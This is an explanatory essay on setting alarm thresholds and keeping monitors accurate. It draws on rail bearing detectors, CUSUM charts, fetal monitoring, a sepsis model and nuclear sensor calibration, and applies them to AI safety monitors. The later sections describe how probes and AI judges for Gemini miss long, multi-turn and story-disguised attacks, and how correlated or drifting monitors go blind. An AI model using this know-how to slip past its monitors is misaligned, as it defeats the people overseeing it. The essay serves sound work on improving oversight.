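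Companies also monitor their own use of AI, where there is less traffic and staff can look into an alarm more closely. OpenAI reported in 2026 that a model was checking 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents, and that people reviewed the more serious alerts within 30 minutes.

### The hot bearing at East Palestine

Railroads have faced the same choice of threshold for decades. Hot-bearing detectors beside the track measure the infrared heat from each wheel bearing as a train passes. North America has more than 6,000 of them, usually about 25 miles apart, according to *Defect detection in freight railcar tapered-roller bearings using vibration techniques* (Tarawneh, Montalvo and Wilson, 2021). The detectors work all day, but each bearing is inspected only periodically, at intervals that depend on the distance to the next detector and the speed of the train.

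On February 3, 2023, a Norfolk Southern train with 149 freight cars derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a bearing on the 23rd car overheated and failed. The Federal Railroad Administration (2024), the US rail safety regulator, published the bearing's readings from the last 11 detectors the train passed. The first nine readings were between 21°F and 44°F above the air temperature, with no upward trend. A sound bearing typically reads 20°F to 25°F above the air temperature. The table begins with the ninth reading.

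| Time | Detector | Bearing above air temperature | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:47 pm | Sebring | 38°F | None |
| 8:13 pm | Salem | 103°F | Non-critical, to an analyst only |
| 8:52 pm | East Palestine | 253°F | Critical, to the crew and the analyst |

Norfolk Southern's system sent a critical alert to the crew only when a bearing was more than 200°F above the air temperature. It sent a non-critical alert to an analyst when a bearing was 170°F to 200°F above the air temperature, when it was 115°F hotter than the bearing at the other end of its axle, or when its readings showed a worrying trend or jump between detectors. The Salem reading was far below the fixed limits, but the jump of 65°F produced a non-critical alert. A security camera that the railroad did not own recorded flames and sparks from the bearing at the same moment.

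One analyst, working from home on a 12-hour shift, handled alerts from the whole Norfolk Southern network. At about 8:13 pm the analyst was dealing with critical alerts on three other trains and did not notice the fourth alert. The company's procedure for that type of alert was to monitor the bearing, talk to the crew and send an email, with no deadline and no requirement to stop the train.

The next detector was 19 miles away. The crew heard its alarm at 8:53:19, when the engineer was already slowing for a red signal, and the bearing failed within about a minute. Thirty-eight cars derailed, 11 of them carrying hazardous materials, and about 2,100 residents had to leave for five days. In the terms used for scheduled tests, the warning period after Salem was about 40 minutes, and the next inspection came 39 minutes after Salem.

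The regulator found that the detectors had worked as designed. It concluded that the desk's procedures and staffing may have contributed to the accident, and that an inspection after the Salem alert might have found the failing bearing in time. The system had detected the change, but its designers had given that kind of change a low priority.

Railroads had a reason to limit stops, because replacing a bearing can hold a train for several hours. Some had tried to catch more faults by removing bearings that ran hotter than the average on their side of the train. Tarawneh and colleagues report that about 40% of the bearings removed between 2001 and 2007 had no discernible defect. Yet detectors also missed 124 severely defective bearings in the United States and Canada from 2010 to 2018, and 117 of these caused derailments. Tarawneh and colleagues propose a competing sensor mounted on the railcar,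 so they have an interest in showing the weaknesses of trackside detectors. Still, their figures include both false alarms and missed defects, and changing the threshold alone could not reduce both.

After the accident, the largest railroads agreed to stop a train for any bearing more than 170°F above the air temperature, and to place detectors an average of 15 miles apart. Fortune (2024) judged that neither measure was likely to have changed the outcome at East Palestine. This is clearly right about the threshold, because no reading fell between 170°F and 200°F. The effect of closer spacing is less certain. If the temperature had risen steadily between the last two detectors, it would have reached about 220°F fifteen miles after Salem, and an alarm there would have given the crew about six more minutes. But heat can take a while to reach the outside of a bearing, where detectors measure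 it, so the reading could have been much lower.

Detectors can't practically be placed close enough together to catch the fastest failures. According to Tarawneh and colleagues, misaligned rollers can generate enough heat to weaken an axle in 60 to 135 seconds. A train at 44 miles an hour travels 0.7 to 1.7 miles in that time.

A later rule change paired a lower threshold with a second check. According to AAR (2026), the railroads' trade association, since July 2025 a car must come out of service if a detector reads 170°F, down from 200°F, and the bearing is confirmed to be hotter than others. Sound bearings can become very hot on a sunny day, so a lower threshold alone would have stopped more healthy trains. The sun warms neighbouring bearings too, so comparing them removes much of that error.

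Railroads are also making more use of trends. Stephens (2024), in *FRA encourages railroads to make better use of hot bearing detector data*, reported that the regulator had updated its advice on collecting, analysing and responding to detector data. According to AAR, the six largest railroads have since adopted a common formula for trends and agreed to share the alerts it produces, although each also keeps its own formula.

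### Adding up small changes with a CUSUM chart

A fixed threshold treats each reading as if it were the first. The CUSUM chart, short for "cumulative sum", also uses earlier readings, so several small deviations in the same direction can together raise an alarm. It takes four steps:

1. Convert the new reading to x, its distance from the healthy average in standard deviations.
2. Add x to the running total S, and subtract a fixed allowance k.
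3. If the result is below zero, set S to zero.
4. Raise an alarm if S exceeds a limit h.

As a formula, the new total is:

S = max(0, previous S + x − k)

This total detects a rise. A two-sided chart keeps a second total, with the sign of x reversed, to detect a fall.

The allowance stops ordinary variation from accumulating. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the best k as half the shift that the engineer wants to detect. The reason lies in the strength of the evidence from each reading. If healthy readings centre on 0 and shifted readings on δ, both with a standard deviation of 1, the logarithm of the ratio of their likelihoods is:

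δx − δ²/2 = δ × (x − δ/2)

A reading halfway between the two averages favours neither explanation, so it adds nothing to the total. A higher reading is evidence of a shift, and a lower one is evidence against it.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through 15 simulated readings. The healthy average is 50 and the standard deviation 5, and after the seventh reading the average rises to about 56.5. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the upper total develops as follows:

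| Reading | Value | x | Total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The chart raises an alarm at the twelfth reading, the fifth after the change. An ordinary control chart, which raises an alarm only when a single reading is more than three standard deviations from the average, raises none here because all 15 readings stay within its limits of 35 and 65.

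Engineers compare such charts by their average run length, the average number of readings before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a shift. The figures below for two-sided charts with k = 0.5 come from *XCHART Statement* (SAS Institute, 1999), and those for the ordinary chart come from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*.

| Shift in the average | Ordinary chart | CUSUM, h = 4 | CUSUM, h = 5 |
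|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 168 | 465 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 | 26.6 | 38.0 |
| 1 standard deviation | 43.9 | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Raising h from 4 to 5 nearly triples the average number of readings before a false alarm, while the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation grows by only two readings. Raising h to 6 has a similar effect, increasing the average to 1,277 readings and the delay to 12.4. A modest extra delay in detecting small, lasting shifts therefore removes many false alarms. The ordinary chart detects large shifts slightly faster than either CUSUM, so engineers often run it alongside a CUSUM.

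An AI operator could use a CUSUM chart to detect the gradual decline that a random sample of traffic can reveal. In the earlier example, a monitor read 10,000 conversations a day, with an error rate of 2% and a standard error of 0.14 percentage points. A rise to 2.14% is a shift of one standard error. An ordinary chart would take about 44 days to detect it. A CUSUM chart with h = 5 would take about 10 days and give a false alarm roughly every 15 months.

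Those run lengths assume that daily readings vary independently around a known average. If office workers use the service on weekdays and students at weekends, the error rate may rise and fall every week, and the operator would have to compare each day with the same day in earlier weeks. Keeping more charts also produces more false alarms, so an operator who kept 100 separate charts with h = 5 would get one about every five days.

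After stopping a process to adjust it, engineers can start both totals at h/2 instead of zero, so that the chart responds quickly if the adjustment has failed. With h = 5, this head start cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.35, but shortens the average run before a false alarm only from 465 readings to 430. An AI operator could do the same after an update, when a fault is more likely than usual.

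A chart of the East Palestine bearing's own history would have raised an alarm at Salem. Its first nine readings average 36°F with a standard deviation of about 9°F, so 103°F was more than seven standard deviations above its average. But a freight car usually has eight bearings, so a train of 149 cars produces 1,192 readings at every detector. With a false alarm every 465 readings, the crew would get two or three false alarms at each detector and about 100 over the 39 detectors that this train passed. A railroad would need a much stricter limit. Six standard deviations on single readings would still have flagged the Salem reading, and in theory would almost never flag a healthy bearing. The true rate of false alarms would be higher, because real readings change with sunshine, speed and the detector itself, and nine readings are too few to estimate a standard deviation well.

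### How many alarms a person can handle

Oil refineries and chemical plants have standards for the number of alarms one control-room operator should receive. Under ISA-18.2, the American standard for alarm management in the process industries, an average of about one alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day, is very likely to be acceptable, and about two is the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes is an alarm flood, and a plant should spend less than 1% of its time in one. Guidance from EEMUA, a British association of equipment users, gives a similar average. These benchmarks come from industry experience, and an operator's real capacity depends on the work each alarm requires.

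Alarms at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, far exceeded such limits before an explosion in 1994. In the last 11 minutes, two operators faced 275 alarms. Many were true alarms set off by effects of the same disturbance, and the operators could not pick out the few that would have helped them find its cause.

By the American benchmark, the 10,009 daily alarms in the AI example would need about 70 people on duty at all times. The 18 that remain after an independent second check would need only one. But a low average is not enough. At Norfolk Southern, four alerts at about the same time were too many for one analyst when three of them required urgent action on different trains.

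The American standard also recommends that about 80% of alarms have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, so that the urgent ones stand out. This helps only if the priorities are right. In the East Palestine case, an analyst used the system as intended by dealing with three critical alerts before a non-critical one, but the non-critical alert was about the train that derailed.

False alarms also change how people respond to true ones. In a laboratory experiment published in 1995, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton asked people to respond to alarms of varying reliability while doing another task. Most participants responded to roughly the same percentage of alarms as were true. If reviewers did the same with the 18 alarms in the example, they would act on about 45% of them and miss about four of the eight harmful conversations that the monitor had correctly flagged. Professional reviewers who can examine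 the evidence should do better than people who only hear an alarm. But experienced staff also dismiss true alarms, as controllers did during the 2010 pipeline spill at Marshall, Michigan.

### Continuous and intermittent monitoring in childbirth

Maintenance engineers rarely have randomised trials comparing inspection with monitoring, but obstetricians do. During labour, a midwife can listen to the baby's heart at set intervals, or a machine can record it continuously. Both methods are meant to detect changes that may mean the baby is short of oxygen, and doctors may respond to them with a caesarean.

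In the trials summarised by Barstow, Gauer and Jamieson, continuous monitoring halved the risk of seizures in newborns compared with listening at intervals. It also increased caesareans by 66% and deliveries with forceps or a vacuum cup by 16%, and had no effect on cerebral palsy or newborn deaths. For every 628 women monitored continuously rather than at intervals, one fewer baby would have a seizure and 11 more women would have a caesarean.

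A 2017 update of the Cochrane review of these trials, by Alfirevic and colleagues, covers 13 trials with more than 37,000 women and reports similar figures, with half as many seizures and 63% more caesareans under continuous monitoring. The evidence on cerebral palsy is too uncertain to conclude that monitoring has no effect. It comes from two trials, and the plausible range runs from slightly fewer cases with continuous monitoring to more than three times as many. The trials are large enough to show the increase in caesareans clearly, but too small to settle the effect on an outcome as rare and serious as cerebral palsy.

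Base rates explain part of the result. In *Uncertain Value of Electronic Fetal Monitoring in Predicting Cerebral Palsy* (1996), Nelson and colleagues studied children born in California. Among single babies of normal birth weight whose heart recordings had certain worrying patterns, only 0.19% developed cerebral palsy. If doctors treated those patterns as alarms for cerebral palsy, there would be more than 500 false alarms for every true one. Many cases also begin before labour, so an operation during labour is too late to prevent them.

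The trials compare whole ways of working, which include the machine, how doctors read it and how willing they are to operate. The staff knew which method they were using, and a continuous recording can show brief changes that would go unnoticed between checks. A hospital with a stricter rule for operating might keep much of the benefit with fewer caesareans, or might achieve neither. The trials still show that more frequent measurement can prevent one harm while causing another, so a comparison that counts only detected faults would miss the harm caused by the monitoring.

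An AI company could run a similar trial by randomly assigning accounts to continuous screening or periodic review and counting the harm and the wrongful refusals in each group. This would work for common problems, such as spam or minor fraud. For harm that occurs in one conversation in a million, even a very large company might wait years for a clear answer, and it could not ethically leave a group unprotected against the worst cases.

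### A hospital sepsis model

An AI monitor used in hospitals produced a comparable burden of alarms. Epic, a large American supplier of health records software, sold a model that calculated every 15 minutes how likely a patient was to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in a 2021 paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

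Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%. At the threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, and sepsis occurred in 843 of them. Its detection rate was 33% and its precision 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Although the base rate was far higher than for rare misuse of a chatbot, a false alarm rate of 17% was enough to make most alarms false.

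The gain over ordinary care was smaller still. Only 183 of the patients the model caught had not received antibiotics in time, so there were about 38 alerts for each patient an alert might have helped. Epic had reported much better accuracy, probably in part because hospitals define the start of sepsis differently and a model can look accurate if it relies on signs that doctors are already treating the patient.

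These results are for an early version of the model. The news outlet STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled it, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Still, hospitals had relied on the early version's threshold before anyone outside Epic had tested it at scale.

### A stopped train and a refused answer

The harm a false alarm does depends on how people or machines respond to it. Stopping a train wrongly can delay it by several hours, hold up other trains and spoil temperature-sensitive freight. The 117 derailments counted by Tarawneh and colleagues caused about $36 million in damage, or roughly $308,000 each. If a stop cost $20,000 (an invented figure), the a/L rule would justify it when the chance of a derailment was above 6.5%. But Norfolk Southern agreed to pay $600 million to settle a class action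 over the East Palestine derailment alone. For a loss of that size, the threshold would be about 0.003%. The average derailment is therefore a poor guide to the threshold for a train carrying hazardous chemicals through a town.

A wrongly refused answer usually costs much less, because the user can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. Suppose each refusal costs $1 and each human review costs $10. With the first monitor in the base-rate example, refusing every flagged conversation would cost about $1,100 for each harmful one stopped, while having people review them all would cost about $11,100. If preventing one harmful conversation were worth $5,000, the operator should refuse automatically, because the monitor's false alarm rate would be acceptable for refusals but too high for human review.

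Even if a false alarm costs $1 on average, it can cost some users much more than others. A student can do without one answer, but a nurse who asks about an overdose may need an answer at once. Scientists may also face repeated refusals. An operator could therefore measure false alarms separately for each profession or type of use, where it knows them.

Stopping an AI agent in the middle of a task can cause harm. If an agent is moving a company's records to a new database, for example, a sudden halt may leave both copies incomplete. In *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring*, Sun, Hu and Ye (2025) analyse a similar problem for machines such as drones. Turning back takes time, and a defective drone can also crash on the way home. They prove that under their model, aborting is never worthwhile after a certain point in a mission, and that before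 that point it is not always best, even when a defect is certain. A monitor for agents may therefore need a higher threshold for halting a task that is nearly complete than for refusing to start it, unless the remaining steps are the harmful ones.

Railroads also know more about their false alarms than AI operators do. A workshop can take a removed bearing apart and see whether it was defective, which is how a bearing manufacturer got the 40% figure. A user who is wrongly refused often leaves without reporting the mistake. To learn its false alarm rate, an AI operator has to pay people to judge a random sample of refusals. At a precision of 0.09%, a sample of 1,000 would contain about one correct refusal.

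## Keeping the monitor accurate as conditions change

An alarm threshold remains suitable only while the monitor's error rates stay the same. Elghazel, Bahi and colleagues (2017) note in *Dependability of Sensor Networks for Industrial Prognostics and Health Management* that work on predicting machine failures usually assumes accurate and complete data, an assumption they describe as far from reality.

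Suppose a pressure reading in a power plant rises by 2% over a year. A failing valve may have raised the pressure. The plant may be running at a higher power, where the new pressure is normal. Or the pressure may be the same as before, and the sensor has drifted. The chart looks the same in all three cases, but the operators should repair the valve in the first, change the expected value in the second and recalibrate the sensor in the third.

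An AI operator has the same problem when the share of conversations that a monitor flags rises from 1.9% to 2.9%. The model may be giving more harmful answers. A security firm may have signed up and begun asking harmless questions about attacks. Or an update may have changed the monitor's scores while the traffic stayed the same.

### Pressure transmitters in nuclear plants

A pressure transmitter turns the pressure in a pipe or tank into an electrical signal. Nuclear plants also use them to measure water levels and flows, and some of the signals can trigger an automatic shutdown. US plants have traditionally calibrated safety-related transmitters at every refuelling outage, about every 18 to 24 months. A technician applies known pressures, compares the signal with each one and adjusts the transmitter if necessary. The accuracy of the technician's equipment is traceable to a national standard.

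Most of these calibrations find nothing to correct. *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment*, a 2006 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), states that fewer than 5% of the 50 to 150 instrument channels calibrated needed maintenance, and that each calibration cost $900 to $2,000. The NRC's 2021 *Draft Safety Evaluation* puts the share at about 10%. A plant with 100 channels would spend $90,000 to $200,000 per outage to find perhaps five to ten faulty ones. The technician may also miscalibrate a working transmitter, and a transmitter that drifts soon after an outage can stay wrong until the next one.

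Online monitoring uses signals the plant already collects. Several transmitters usually measure the same pressure, so a computer can average their readings and calculate how far each is from the average. A small deviation is acceptable, a larger one means staff should calibrate the transmitter at the next outage, and a very large one means they must treat it as inoperable.

Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, used this method alongside scheduled calibration, so the two could be compared directly. They gave the same result for 81.8% of calibrations. In 17.7%, online monitoring flagged a transmitter the technician found to be sound, and in about 0.5% it missed one the technician found to be faulty. The share of faults missed is higher than 0.5%, because these percentages are of all calibrations. If 10% of the transmitters needed adjustment, as in the US data, 1,000 calibrations would include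 100 faults and monitoring would miss about 5 of them, a detection rate of about 95%. If only 5% needed adjustment, the detection rate would be about 90%.

The figures come from Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS), which sells the method, although the regulator reviewed them. AMS argued that the misses were acceptable because technicians would have made more mistakes under the old schedule.

### The regulator's conditions

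The NRC first approved the general idea in 2000, with 14 conditions. NRC lists them, and four are especially relevant to AI monitors:

- The method must distinguish a real change in the plant from drift in the instrument.
- The plant must allow for the uncertainty in the estimated pressure when it sets its limits.
- The plant must normally exclude instruments that always read near the top or bottom of their range.
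- Before each scheduled use, staff must test the monitoring software with simulated signals of known accuracy.

Shumaker writes in *Resolving the Regulatory Issues with Implementation of Online Monitoring Technologies* that the industry found a few of the 14 conditions too restrictive and expensive, and did not use the approval. In August 2021 the NRC accepted a method from AMS, which has since reported licence approvals for six reactor units.

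The draft of that decision set five conditions for each plant. The plant must propose changes to its technical specifications. It must attribute any error to the transmitter until tests show that other equipment in the signal path is responsible. If it has stopped testing how quickly transmitters respond, it must check that its reasons for stopping still hold. If its limit for flagging drift departs from the AMS method, it must justify that limit. It must also explain its "backstop", the longest time that a group of transmitters may run before a technician calibrates at least one of them.

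The regulator also looked at what the comparison could not detect. Monitoring for drift can identify 31 of 35 ways that a transmitter can fail. A transmitter may also read 100 units in normal operation but have to trigger a shutdown at 140, and agreement at 100 is weak evidence about its accuracy at 140. A plant must keep calibrating an instrument on a schedule unless it can show that the instrument is reliable over the part of the range that normal operation never reaches.

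### Four sensors and a shared error

Take four transmitters that all correctly read 100. If one drifts up by 2%, the readings are 102, 100, 100 and 100, and their average is 100.5. The faulty transmitter is now 1.5 above the average, and the other three are 0.5 below it. In general, if one of n sensors drifts by δ, its distance from the average is:

δ × (1 − 1/n)

The average includes the drifting sensor's own reading, so comparing the sensor with that average understates its error. Comparing the sensor with the average of the other three would show the full 2%.

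If two of the four drift up by 2%, the average is 101, with two readings 1 above it and two 1 below. The computer can detect the disagreement but cannot identify which pair is wrong. If all four drift up by 2%, the average is 102 and every deviation is zero, so the computer detects no problem even though all four readings are wrong.

Drift can make a sensor look more accurate. Westinghouse's *Instrument Monitoring Methods and Best Practices* (2025) describes one of four water-level transmitters drifting towards the group's average, so that it appears to agree more closely with the others. This can happen because healthy sensors' readings often differ by small, steady amounts. If the software learns each transmitter's usual distance from the average, it can flag a change in either direction.

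At the Millstone Unit 3 plant in Connecticut in 1987, oil gradually leaked from the sealed sensing parts of several Rosemount transmitters, and the NRC states that the entire group drifted in the same direction. Rosemount traced the leaks to a failed glass-to-metal seal. The plant stayed within its design limits, but the NRC warned that such a failure could be difficult to detect during operation. This is the only case noted in decades of experience, according to the 2006 report, and in several later studies transmitters drifted randomly. The risk of shared drift therefore seems small, but comparing the transmitters with one another cannot rule it out.

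A reference measurement can reveal an error that all four transmitters share. For example, a technician might apply a pressure of exactly 100 to one of them and see it read 102. The reference has to come from outside the group, because a fifth transmitter with the same leaking seal would have given the same reading as the other four. Under the proposal that the NRC considered in 2000, staff would calibrate one transmitter in a group at each outage, so a group of four would take four fuel cycles.

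Engineers can also use a model to predict pressure from other measurements, such as temperature and flow. The prediction can reveal when pressure sensors have drifted together between calibrations, because the other instruments have different faults. But the model learns from past plant data, so those records must be accurate and cover the conditions in which it will operate.

### How an AI monitor loses accuracy

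A classifier with fixed weights does not age as a transmitter does, but it can lose accuracy when something around it changes.

An update to the monitored model can disable a probe by changing the activations that the probe reads. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, which measures how far the activations point in one direction. Suppose harmful requests score 4 and the threshold is 3. If an update rotates the direction that represents harm by 60 degrees, the same requests score 4 × cos 60° = 2, and the probe misses them all. A monitor that reads only text avoids this problem, though it may make more errors if the new model writes in a different style.

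Changes in users affect both kinds of monitor. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of change in data. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input does not, as when a security firm starts asking new kinds of harmless questions. In label shift, one class of case becomes more common but otherwise looks the same, as when attackers send more of their usual requests. In concept drift, the right answer for the same input changes. A request to send an unusual message to a server might be harmless until someone discovers that the message crashes a widely used program.

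Longer conversations can make a monitor miss harm or raise false alarms, depending on how it combines its scores. Suppose a monitor averages a probe's token scores, and the probe gives 9 to each of 40 harmful tokens and −1 to every other token. In a prompt of 80 tokens, the average is (360 − 40)/80 = 4. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, which is what a prompt with no harmful tokens would score.

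Using the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If one harmless token in a million gets a high score by chance, a harmless prompt of 80 tokens has a 0.008% chance of a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance.

### The Gemini probes under changed inputs

Kramár and colleagues measured these effects at Google DeepMind, using probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses on public versions of Gemini. They trained the probes on short prompts and conversations of several turns, but left very long prompts out of the training data for most probes. To test the probes, they made long prompts by surrounding a request with computer code, and the harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens. They also made disguised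 attacks by having Gemini 2.5 Pro hide each harmful request in a story.

They also used three Gemini models as judges, all with the same written instructions. The table shows three of the probes and all three judges.

| Monitor | Harmless coding prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
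| Probe, average over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Probe, highest-scoring tokens | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Probe, highest average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 33.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 41.8% |

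The probe that averaged over all tokens missed nearly every long attack, and the one that used the highest-scoring tokens flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. A probe that took a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and used the highest average largely solved both problems. A stray token has less effect on such an average, while a harmful passage fills the whole run and keeps the average high. Another type of probe, trained on long prompts, also worked. It missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, but training on long prompts was 22 times as expensive.

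Some changes in inputs did no damage. These three probes flagged less than 2% of the harmless coding prompts, even though the prompts came from a different Google product than the training traffic. Attacks spread over several turns were harder to detect, even though the training data included some. The ten-token probe missed about three times as many of these as it did short attacks, and five times as many disguised attacks as short ones. An operator who tested the probe only on short attacks would therefore overestimate its detection rate if attackers changed their methods.

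Replacing the judging model also changed the results, even with the same instructions. On harmless security questions that resemble attacks, Flash raised false alarms 14.1% of the time and Pro 6.7%, but Pro missed nearly twice as many short attacks. Given 1,000 such questions and 100 short attacks, Flash would flag about 232 prompts and Pro about 151. An operator who switched from Flash to Pro could see alarms fall by about a third and conclude that attacks had become rarer. Each judge gave a verdict without a score, so the operator could not restore the old balance between false alarms and missed attacks by adjusting a threshold. The researchers tried eight other sets of instructions and found no significant improvement.

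Even retraining a probe on the same data produces a slightly different monitor, because training starts from random values. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. Their study is a limited guide to other monitors because it covers only cyberattacks and only user prompts, and many of its comparisons have wide margins of error. It also compares different sets of inputs at a single point in time, and does not follow a monitor through months of service or an update to the watched model.

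### Correcting a count for the monitor's errors

An operator who knows a monitor's error rates can estimate how much harm the traffic really contains. With p again for the base rate (also called the prevalence), d for the detection rate and f for the false alarm rate, the share that the monitor flags is:

q = p × d + (1 − p) × f

Solving for p gives:

p = (q − f) / (d − f)

Suppose the detection rate is 90%, the false alarm rate is 1% and the true prevalence is 1%. The monitor then flags 0.9% + 0.99%, or about 1.9%, of conversations. The correction gives (0.0189 − 0.01)/0.89 = 1%, which matches the true prevalence.

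If the false alarm rate drifts to 2% and nothing else changes, the monitor flags 0.9% + 1.98%, or about 2.9%. An operator who still uses the old error rates estimates the prevalence as (0.0288 − 0.01)/0.89 = 2.1%. Harm appears to have doubled, although the true prevalence is still 1%.

Two errors can also cancel out. If the detection rate falls from 90% to about 50% while the false alarm rate rises from 1% to 1.4%, the monitor still flags 1.9%, so the chart stays flat even though the monitor misses five times as much harm as before. As with the four transmitters that drift together, a steady reading does not show that the monitor is accurate.

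The correction is useful only for fairly common problems, because an error in the false alarm rate produces an error of about the same size in the estimated prevalence. To measure a harm that occurs in one conversation in a million, the operator must know the false alarm rate to within much less than one in a million. Otherwise the estimate could be many times too high, or even negative.

### Finding out what changed

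People can supply the outside reference by labelling a random sample of conversations. In the example where flags rise to 2.9%, labelling 50 flagged conversations is enough to distinguish the two main explanations. About 33 of the 50 will be harmful if harm has doubled and the monitor is unchanged, compared with about 16 if the false alarm rate has doubled.

Finding missed harm takes far more labels. At the original error rates, only about one in 1,000 unflagged conversations is harmful, and when the detection rate falls to 50%, this rises to about five in 1,000. Reviewers would have to read thousands of conversations to measure the change well.

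Measuring the monitor's detection rate takes less work with seeded faults. The operator sends known harmful requests through the same route as production traffic and counts how many the monitor catches. If it sends 200, a monitor with a 90% detection rate should catch about 180, and one with a 50% rate about 100. The operator has to label the test requests in its own records so that they don't distort the statistics or lead staff to investigate a user who doesn't exist. It should also prevent the watched model from carrying out any dangerous action in response.

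Seeding attacks into the monitor's traffic is like testing the plant's software with simulated signals. It also tests the monitor on inputs that are rare in ordinary traffic, just as calibrating a transmitter at 140 units tests it above its normal reading of 100. But the measured detection rate applies only to attacks like the seeded ones, so the set should include long, multi-turn and disguised attacks, and testers should add new ones as attack methods change.

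Fixed reference cases help operators tell whether the monitor or the traffic has changed. The operator saves a set of harmless and harmful conversations with their scores, and reruns the monitor on them after every update. For a judge that reads text, a shift in scores beyond its usual variation between runs means the judge or its instructions have changed. For a probe, the new version of the watched model has to process the saved text first, so a shift can come from either the model or the probe. If the scores stay the same while flags in production rise, the cause is more likely the traffic or the watched model's responses. A fixed set gradually becomes less like real use, and it loses its value as a test if developers train the monitor on it.

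When an operator replaces a monitor, it can run the old and new versions on the same traffic for a while, as Sizewell B did with its two methods. Reviewers then need to label only a sample of the conversations where the monitors disagree, because in the rest both are right or both are wrong. Suppose the monitors disagree on 5,000 conversations and reviewers label 200 of them at random. If the new monitor is right in 140 and the old one in the other 60, the new one makes about 2,000 fewer errors across the 5,000. This comparison cannot reveal attacks that both monitors miss, so the operator still needs seeded faults.

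Human labels can be wrong too. When AMS compared online monitoring with manual calibration at other plants, the few disagreements could usually be plausibly explained by problems with the manual work, such as imprecise technique or faulty test equipment. An AI operator can have two people independently label some of the same conversations. It can also give reviewers old cases again to check whether their standards have changed.

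### Statistical tests that need few labels

Dolin and colleagues propose a way to decide when a change is large enough to act on. They write about medical AI. A review they cite found that only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. Checks are often manual and done only occasionally, and the correct diagnoses to compare against may arrive late or never.

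Their method first uses a statistical test to compare recent data with data from before deployment. If the difference is significant, a second test checks whether performance has fallen by more than an amount τ that the users have agreed to tolerate. If M₀ is the earlier performance and M₁ the current one, the starting hypothesis is that M₀ − M₁ is at most τ, and it is rejected only if the evidence is strong enough. An unimportant drop therefore does not count as a failure merely because a huge sample makes it detectable. Staff then look for the groups of patients most affected, since average performance can be good even when results for some groups are poor.

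Suppose an AI monitor used to detect 90% of attacks, and the operator can tolerate a fall to 85%. If the true rate has fallen to 80%, the operator would need about 340 labelled attacks for an 80% chance of showing that it is below 85%, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. Comparing the length or subject of new inputs with those of earlier ones requires no labels, so the operator can run that check all the time.

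The operator can get by with even fewer labels by checking results in batches and stopping early if they are clear, or by labeling only the most informative conversations. Both techniques require adjusted calculations. Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm, so a monthly test with a 5% risk each time has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Conversations chosen because they are difficult to label do not represent ordinary traffic.

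A test for changed inputs can also miss concept drift, in which the inputs look the same but the right answers have changed. Operators should therefore label a small random sample on a schedule even when no test has found a change, much as a nuclear plant calibrates a transmitter when its backstop date arrives. Dolin and colleagues exclude large language models, and they argue for an approach without showing that it improves care. They also say that these tests can be weak when data have many dimensions, as conversations do.

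### Monitors from the same model family

An operator might hope to avoid labelling by using several AI judges and checking whether they agree. Agreement is good evidence only if the judges tend to make different errors. Suppose each of two judges misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, both miss 1%. If the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is:

0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

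With a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 5.5%, more than five times that for independent judges. Models from one family often share training data and methods, and a company may update them together, much as one faulty seal affected a whole group of transmitters.

The Gemini study gives some evidence that monitors from the same family can make different mistakes. Its cascade did slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. This could happen only if the probe, which reads Flash's own activations, was right in some cases where the judge was wrong. But the difference was within the margin of error, and Kramár and colleagues do not report how often both missed the same attack.

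Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the disguised attacks, so they partly test whether a model overlooks its own work. As a judge, Pro missed 33.9% of them, while Flash missed 20.7%. However, Pro also missed more of the short attacks, which human experts had selected and labelled, and the ratio between the two models' miss rates was slightly larger there. These figures therefore do not show that Pro is especially bad at catching attacks it wrote.

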